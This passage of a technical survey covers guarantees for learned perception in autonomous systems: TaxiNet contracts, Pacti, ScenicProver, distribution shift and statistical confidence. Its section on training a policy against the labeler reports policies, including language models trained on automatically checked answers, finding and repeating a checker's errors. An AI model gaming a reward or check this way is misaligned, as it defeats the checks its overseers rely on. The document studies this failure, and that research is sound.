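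Steering doesn't have the property, because a car at the left edge of its lane has to steer right and a car at the right edge has to steer left. Whichever of the two states ranks as riskier, the command that keeps that car in its lane can push the other car out. The theorem therefore supports correcting distances much better than correcting lane positions, although Miao and colleagues apply it to both.

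They tested the module in the CARLA driving simulator on 54 scenarios, which combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With true distances and lane positions, the car was safe in all 54. With its neural networks, it was safe in only 9, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In those 33 scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction didn't keep it safe by making it stop or drive very slowly.

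In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the set of states the module considered, according to the logs. Miao and colleagues learn this set from about 5,000 recorded examples, using a neural network that outputs a range of possible states. On test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The result also depended strongly on the steering method. Each method had 15 unsafe scenarios, and the correction made all 15 safe with one method, 12 with another and 6 with the third, although the cameras, roads and weather were the same. This may be because each method leads the car into different situations, some of which the examples covered better than others.

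### Deriving the condition from the requirement

Li and colleagues fit their condition to a particular network, whereas *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives one without using the network. The goal is the weakest assumption, which a perception component meets if and only if the whole system is safe with it. Any correct contract for the same system must be at least as strict as this assumption.

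The example is again TaxiNet, the network that guides aircraft along taxiways. A finite automaton models the controller and the aircraft, with three classes for position (left, center, right) and three for heading (left, straight, right). The model allows any of the nine possible estimates at every step. An algorithm marks the states in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. It then works backwards, also marking any state from which the aircraft's own motion leads to a failure that no later estimate can prevent. The sequences of estimates that never lead to a marked state form the weakest assumption.

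From this Păsăreanu and colleagues extract a requirement for each true state, a list of the estimates that do not cause a failure. Their published automaton gives these numbers:

| True state of the aircraft | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|
| At the center, pointing straight | 9 |
| At the center, pointing left or right | 6 |
| At one side, pointing straight | 6 |
| At one side, pointing further outwards | 3 |

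When the aircraft is at the center and pointing straight, it can survive any single turn, so every estimate is acceptable. When it is on the right side and pointing right, it must turn left. Three estimates make the controller turn left, including one with the wrong heading and one with the wrong position.

An ordinary accuracy test would count both of those as errors. Based on the error rates in the study's appendix, and assuming that errors in position and heading are independent, TaxiNet identifies this state exactly in only 31% of images but gives an acceptable estimate in 74%. The estimates for the other 26% would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. If a network met the requirement on every image in every state, the modeled aircraft would be certain to be safe, but TaxiNet is far from meeting it.

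Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the system before a dangerous estimate reaches the controller. The monitor receives only the estimates, not the true state. But in their model the starting state is known, each estimate leads to one command, and each command moves the aircraft in one way, so the monitor can calculate the true state from the estimates even when those estimates are wrong. The 101 position classes and three headings give 303 combinations, two of which the aircraft can't reach, and the monitor has exactly 301 states. If wind or a wet surface moved the real aircraft differently, the calculated state would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer hold.

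The model checker confirmed that the monitored system never fails in the model. However, as taxiing continues, the probability that the monitor has stopped the system approaches 100%, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate network.

### The detection rates that a requirement demands

A tool called Pacti (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) does a similar calculation with probabilities. In Pacti, a contract consists of assumptions about a component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the controller, an operation called the quotient computes a contract for the missing perception component. The whole system meets its contract if the controller and the perception component each meet theirs.

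Their example is the car that has to stop for pedestrians but not for other objects or an empty crossing. The required probability of handling a pedestrian correctly depends on the distance d to the crossing, which lies between 1 and 10:

P(correct) ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d).

Let TP be the share of pedestrians that the classifier reports as pedestrians. Using Markov chains built from confusion matrices, Incer and colleagues find that the controller achieves

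P(correct) ≥ 1.58 × TP − 0.622, if TP is at least 0.6.

The quotient requires the second right-hand side to be at least as large as the first. Solving for TP gives

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The classifier must recognize about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 71% at distance 5. Beyond a distance of 6.7, the formula gives less than 60%, but the contract still requires 60% because the bound on the controller covers only classifiers that recognize at least that share. For other objects and for an empty crossing, such limits alone determine the required rates. The computed rates are therefore sufficient, but a worse classifier might also suffice.

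The calculation can also show that even perfect detection would not be enough to guarantee a requirement. With TP = 1, the controller's bound guarantees only 95.8%. If the system contract required 99% at every distance, Pacti would return a minimum detection rate of 102%, and the engineers would have to improve the controller or find a tighter bound for it.

Incer and colleagues fit the controller's bound to a limited number of sampled confusion matrices but did not prove that it holds for all the others. A classifier can also meet the required rate on average and still miss the same pedestrian in every frame.

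### Failure probability and statistical confidence

The detection rate in such a contract has to be estimated from tests, so any statement about it involves two probabilities. One is the share of future runs in which the component fails. The other is the chance that the tests were unrepresentative and led to a wrong bound on that share.

Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that a camera fails in at most 1% of runs, and other tests show the same for the brakes. The car is safe whenever both work.

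- Failure probability: if both limits are correct, at least one component fails in at most 1% + 1% = 2% of runs.
- Confidence: each limit is wrong with probability at most 5%, so at least one is wrong with probability at most 10%.

The car therefore fails in at most 2% of runs, with 90% confidence. Both additions are union bounds, so neither the failures nor the tests need to be independent. If the tests are independent, the confidence rises to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Both failure rates must be measured per run of the complete car, not per image.

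With ten such components, the limit is 10% with a confidence of only 50%. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure limit. If no test fails, showing a 1% limit for one component takes 299 runs at 95% confidence and 528 at 99.5%, which would restore 95% confidence for all ten together. Lowering the total limit to 1% requires a limit of 0.1% for each component, which takes about 5,300 runs at 99.5% confidence.

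Testing components separately saves work only if engineers can replace some of the tests with proofs or reuse earlier results. For the car with two components, 114 successful runs of the whole car would establish the same 2% limit at 90% confidence, whereas testing the components separately takes 299 successful runs of each.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that does this bookkeeping automatically. Its contracts are pairs (A, G) of temporal formulas, and a trace satisfies a contract if it violates the assumption A or satisfies the guarantee G. For each contract, the tool records a probability p and a confidence c, meaning that with confidence c, at least a share p of all runs satisfies the contract. The evidence can take three forms:

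- Tests: the tool simulates random runs and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower limit.
- Proof: a program called Lean checks a mathematical proof that every trace satisfies the contract, which gives p = 1 with certainty.
- Assumption: the user enters p and c, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

Rules then combine the results for contracts 1 and 2:

| What the engineer wants to show | Probability | Confidence |
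|---|---|---|
| A weaker contract that follows from contract 1 | p₁ | c₁ |
| Both contracts hold | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁ × c₂ |
| Contract 1 covers a share w of the runs, contract 2 the rest | w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂ | c₁ × c₂ |

Multiplying the confidences requires independent evidence for each contract. Vin and colleagues assume this independence, but they also note that one simulation can test several contracts, in which case the evidence isn't independent. The union bound, c₁ + c₂ − 1, would still be valid, and at 99.9% confidence in each contract, it is only 0.0001 percentage points lower than the product.

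They argue that after changing one component, engineers need to reanalyze only that component. This is right for proofs, which hold for every trace. But a new controller can invalidate old tests of an unchanged camera, and it would also invalidate the mountain car's calibration runs.

Their first case study is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead (figures are from a 2026 revision). The car estimates the distance by taking the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same bound in clear weather. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The two guarantees together cover 35% of the runs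 without any tests, and the tool spends its simulation time on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool gives a probability of at least 95.59% that the distance estimate is accurate throughout a run. The user also assumes that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs. A Lean proof shows that accurate distances, working brakes and a correct controller keep the car far enough away. The car therefore stays far enough away with a probability of at least 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, with 99.8% confidence. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, eight hours of tests gave 91.55%.

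Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but the assurance case in their appendix shows that this test also checks only the distance estimate. A single inaccurate reading makes a run count as a failure, even if the car never gets too close. Counting as failures only the runs in which the car gets too close might give a better result than either figure.

Their published counts also make the size of the gain doubtful. Across all conditions, 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%) had an inaccurate estimate. In the difficult conditions alone, 197 of 3,643 did (5.4%). If the easy conditions never produce an inaccurate estimate, the overall rate should be only about 3.6%. The observed rate is higher, so either the simulated sensors sometimes violate their guarantees or the two experiments differed in some other way. At a rate of 3.6%, the version without guarantees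 would have reached about 94.4%, and the tests saved would account for only about 0.2 points of the 3-percentage-point gain.

The second case study is a better comparison, because its baseline really does test the whole system. A drone flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, while approaching either one when it is far away. Specifications for its two position sensors and its flight response cover 53% of the runs. No simulated flight failed in either version:

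| Eight hours of simulation | Simulated flights | Flights covered by proof | Lower limit, at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drone | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| With contracts | 1,738 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The contracts halve the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%, as expected when about half of the flights need no simulation. But the 0.19% bound is valid only if the three specifications always hold. If each failed in 0.1% of flights, the union bound would add 0.3 percentage points, for a total of 0.49%, which is more than the 0.39% from testing the whole drone.

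## What happens when the labeler is used outside its test conditions

TaxiNet, the camera network that guides aircraft along taxiways, misidentifies the heading class in 8.75% of bright test images and 46.13% of dark ones, about five times as often. Watson and colleagues found these rates by computing a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition. The original TaxiNet study had combined bright and dark images in one matrix.

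The kinds of error also change. The table gives some of the published counts for images in which the aircraft is at the center of the taxiway and TaxiNet also places it there. Negative headings count as left.

| Lighting | True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Left | 233 | 4 | 0 |
| Bright | Straight | 44 | 964 | 30 |
| Bright | Right | 1 | 3 | 258 |
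| Dark | Left | 473 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark | Straight | 621 | 499 | 14 |
| Dark | Right | 23 | 188 | 84 |

In the dark, most of TaxiNet's errors shift the reported heading to the left. It often reports straight headings as left and right headings as straight. A controller that corrects the reported heading would turn a straight aircraft to the right and then often leave it pointing there.

### Combining the lighting conditions

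Watson and colleagues model 20 steps of taxiing in each kind of light. For every starting state s, they compute the probability b(s) that the aircraft fails during those 20 steps, and the probability A(s, s′) that it gets through them and ends in state s′. If one stretch of taxiing follows another, then

P(failure from s) = b₁(s) + Σ A₁(s, s′) × b₂(s′), summed over all states s′.

The first term covers failures in the first stretch, and the sum covers aircraft that survive it and fail in the second. In a small example from the paper, a system has two states, with failure probabilities of 20% and 10% per stretch. If it starts a stretch in the first state, it ends in that state with probability 60% and in the second state with probability 20%. Its probability of failing within two stretches, starting from the first state, is therefore 20% + 60% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 34%.

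The next table gives the results for TaxiNet over 40 steps. Each value is the worst case over all starting distributions in which at least 90% of aircraft start as described. The rest can start anywhere on the taxiway.

| Lighting | Start centered and straight | Start near the center, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
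| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The last row uses a single matrix for all the images, as if the light changed at random at every step. The resulting 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one.

Most of the 3.0% comes from aircraft that start badly. In bright light, aircraft that start on the far right can fail with probability 21.5%, so the worst tenth of starts contributes at least 2.15 percentage points. An aircraft that is certain to start centered and straight therefore fails with probability at most about 1%. In the dark, the same kind of calculation gives a failure probability of at least 50%. Failures are thus about fifty times as frequent in the dark as in bright light, although label errors are five times as frequent.

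The order of the conditions matters too, especially for aircraft that start near the center with any heading. They probably do better in "bright, then dark" because they can straighten out while TaxiNet still works well.

If the order isn't known in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting distribution that still holds for the surviving aircraft after each stretch. If every stretch that starts under this condition fails with probability at most ε, then k stretches in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For arbitrary mixtures of bright and dark, they find such a condition with ε = 30.6%, which gives a bound of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five, too high to be very useful. For bright light alone, with ε = 1%, the bound is still below 10% after ten stretches.

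Changing the route can have a similar effect to changing the light. Watson and colleagues also modeled a small racing car that estimates its position with a laser scanner. Its controller completes every turn if it starts straight and receives true positions. With estimated positions, the car failed with probability up to 33.8% on a loop of four left turns, but only 6.9% on four right turns. An engineer who tested the car only on the right-turn loop would greatly underestimate the risk on the left-turn loop.

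### Checking whether a verified model still fits

Separate matrices don't help with untested conditions, such as dusk. Peper and colleagues start from an interval model like the one for the braking car, which gives a lower limit of 1 − β on the probability of success. They then ask how likely the labeler's error probabilities in a new environment are to stay within the model's ranges.

This requires runs from the new environment with known true states. The check has three steps:

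1. In each state of the model, count how often the labeler gives each possible estimate in the new runs.
2. Use Bayes' rule to turn the counts into a probability distribution over the unknown error probabilities, starting from a uniform prior.
3. Draw many sets of error probabilities from this distribution and record what share of them lies within the model's ranges.

Suppose the model allows an obstacle detector's probability of success in a certain state to be between 77% and 97%. If the detector finds the obstacle in 45 of 50 new images, the confidence that its probability of success is still in that range is 98%. If it finds the obstacle in only 35 of 50, the confidence is 11%. With no new images, the confidence would be 20%, because the range covers a fifth of all possible probabilities. A low value can mean that conditions have changed or just that there is too little data.

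If the confidence that the whole model fits is 1 − γ, the guarantee for the new environment becomes

with confidence 1 − γ, the probability of success is at least 1 − β.

Wider ranges raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed success rate. The chance that the next run succeeds is at least (1 − γ) × (1 − β), so a 90% guarantee that applies with 80% confidence ensures only a 72% chance of success.

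This guarantee requires the error probabilities to be within their ranges in every state at once. But in their experiments, Peper and colleagues use the median confidence over all states, because states with few images have very low values. The median can be 70% even if confidence is zero in almost half the states. Using the lowest value would not be enough either. The method treats the states as independent, so in one of their models, which has 576 states, even 99% confidence in each state would give only 0.3% confidence in all of them together.

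The median did work well as an alarm. In one simulation, an agent had to get within 2 units of a target whose position it could only estimate. In four sets of runs from the original environment, the median confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias, it was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 51%. This was an easy test, because even the smallest bias, 2.45 units, was larger than the target's radius. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they couldn't tell whether those environments were still within the model.

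In the original environment, the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. Even with the highest median, 78%, this gives only a 45% chance that the next run succeeds. All 1,000 runs in each set succeeded, which shows with 99% confidence that the success rate is above 99%. With that many complete runs from the new environment, counting successes directly gives a much stronger guarantee than the model does. The model is more useful for checking a new requirement or a new controller without repeating the runs.

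### From test error to deployment error

Without data from the new conditions, an engineer needs another way to relate the labeler's measured error to its error in use. Suppose the labeler mislabels a fraction ε of the test states, where a state includes everything that affects the label, such as the lighting.

Like the two cars at the crossing, two copies of the system in the same circumstances, one acting on estimated labels and the other on true labels, behave identically until the first wrong label. At that step, the copy using true labels is therefore also in a state that the labeler labels incorrectly.

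Let C be a number such that, at every step, the copy with true labels is at most C times as likely to be in any set of states as a random test example. The probability that it is in a state where the labeler is wrong is then at most C × ε at each step. Adding this up over T steps gives

P(the labels ever disagree during the run) ≤ T × C × ε.

With an error of 0.0001 and 100 steps, the bound is 1% if C = 1 and 50% if C = 50. If C = 100, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed it.

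The test data therefore only has to cover the states that the system visits under true labels, not the situations that follow a mistake.

A larger C requires more test examples. To keep the bound at 1% with C = 50, the error rate has to be below 0.000002. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million test examples without an error, compared with 30,000 for C = 1.

In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) proves a formal version of this for learned verifiers, which are models that judge whether each step in a chain of reasoning is valid. This version allows a different C for each step and replaces T × C with the sum of the C values. An expert labels selected examples, and the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of that sum, so going from C = 1 to C = 50 takes few additional labels. But the number of unlabeled examples to search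 through can be enormous.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The correct verdict depends only on which side of a flat boundary the example's features lie. The features are a fixed list of numbers that describes the example.
- The expert never makes a mistake.
- The feature vectors of the examples cover all directions (or their opposites), and no flat boundary through the origin contains a positive share of them.
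- C has a known upper limit.

If a fixed program turns text into features, some individual feature vectors have positive probability, so the text fails the third condition. Sharma makes no claim about the features that language models compute.

The theorem also has a version for cases in which C has no upper limit, but its bound is much weaker. Suppose an engineer knows only that the root mean square of the ratio between deployment and test probabilities is at most 2 at each step. For 100 steps, the bound is then 200 × √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 200%, and a bound of 1% requires an ε of one in 400 million.

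Sharma also shows that a low test error can't guarantee anything about states that testing never produces. If testing used only daytime images, a labeler that was right on every daytime image and wrong on every night image would have zero test error, but it would fail at the first step after dark.

### Training a policy against the labeler

C can rise sharply when a policy learns from the labeler's output. For the mining robot that learned to go straight to the one mislabeled mineral cell out of six, C is 6. In general, a policy that finds where the labeler is wrong and stays there raises C to at least 1/ε, so C × ε is at least 1, however small the measured error was.

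According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, a score's errors tend to average out when people use it to select among recordings that were made without it. But when the score is used as a training reward, training pushes the policy toward inputs on which the score is wrong, and one rare region of wrong scores can make the score useless.

Similar evidence comes from language models trained on automatically checked answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. Wrong answers that reliably pass the check cause learning to stall or collapse, whereas random errors mostly delay it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

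If training changes the policy only slightly, an old test result may still be usable. Suppose that in every state, the old and new policies can share their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 99.9%. Over a 100-step run, the probability that they ever choose differently is at most 10%. If the old policy had a 1% chance of meeting a wrong label during such a run, the new one has at most an 11% chance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses this argument to limit how far a new policy can move away from the states where a learned world model has been checked. It also warns against reusing the old certificate if the new policy takes actions missing from the validation data.

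Conformal bounds carry over in a similar way. If no set of runs is more than C times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, a bound that fails in 1% of the old runs fails in at most C% of the new ones. To keep 95% coverage, engineers have to calibrate at 99% if C = 5 and at 99.9% if C = 50.

For whole runs, though, C can be very large even if the policy barely changes. If the new policy is up to 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose certain actions at each of 100 steps, some runs can become 1.1^100, or almost 14,000, times as likely. As with the shield, recording new calibration runs with the final policy is usually easier.

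### When the reference labels are wrong or missing

A test doesn't measure the labeler's error against the truth, but against reference labels, which usually come from people or from a better sensor. If the labeler agrees with the reference and the reference is correct, the labeler is correct too. Therefore

true error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the reference + error rate of the reference.

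Suppose a pedestrian detector disagrees with human annotators on 0.01% of images, and the annotators are wrong on 0.5%. The detector's true error rate is then between 0.49% and 0.51%, because it shares nearly all of the annotators' mistakes. This can easily happen if the detector was trained on labels by the same people. With C = 1 and 100 steps, using an error rate of 0.51% instead of 0.01% raises the bound on the probability of any wrong label during the run from 1% to 51%.

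Suppose we have a million images from a new city and the detector's outputs for them, but no reference labels. We could see the same images and outputs whether the detector is always right or always wrong. An upper bound on the detector's error rate calculated from this data alone has to hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than 100%. Good test results from another city don't lower the bound unless we assume something about how the two cities are related.

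A second detector doesn't solve the problem by itself. If two detectors disagree on 2% of images, at least one is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 2%. They could also both be wrong on all the other images, so a useful upper limit requires further assumptions. For example, if both have the same error rate below 50% and their errors are independent, that rate must be about 1%. But independence is doubtful when both cameras are in the same fog.

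In an example from Sharma, stronger assumptions replace test data from the places where the system will operate. The correct verdict again depends on which side of a flat boundary a state lies. Every state the system can reach is on a known finite list and lies at least a known distance from the boundary. Expert labels for sufficiently varied states can then determine, with high probability, the correct verdict for every state on the list, even if none of the listed states was labeled. Nobody knows such a boundary or distance for a camera image of a street.

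### Assumptions in published guarantees

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time protection of systems such as cars and robots. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, including some that the papers didn't state explicitly. They define an assumption as what allows a guarantee about a model to apply to the real system. One of their examples is that the data in use follows the same distribution as the training and calibration data.

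Assumptions about the model were the most common in the surveyed papers. Assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified, and those about neural networks were rarely explicit. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, but it often applied only to certain starting states. The survey covered a selection of papers with clear guarantees, so it doesn't show how often companies omit such assumptions from safety claims about products.

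Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin recommend that researchers describe their assumptions about perception precisely enough to test them. For example, "TaxiNet gets at most 9% of headings wrong" is too imprecise, because it holds for the bright test images but not the dark ones. A testable version would specify the range of brightness, the airport, the source of the true headings and the camera positions. An operator could then check the brightness before the aircraft starts to move, and leave the steering to the pilot if it is outside that range.
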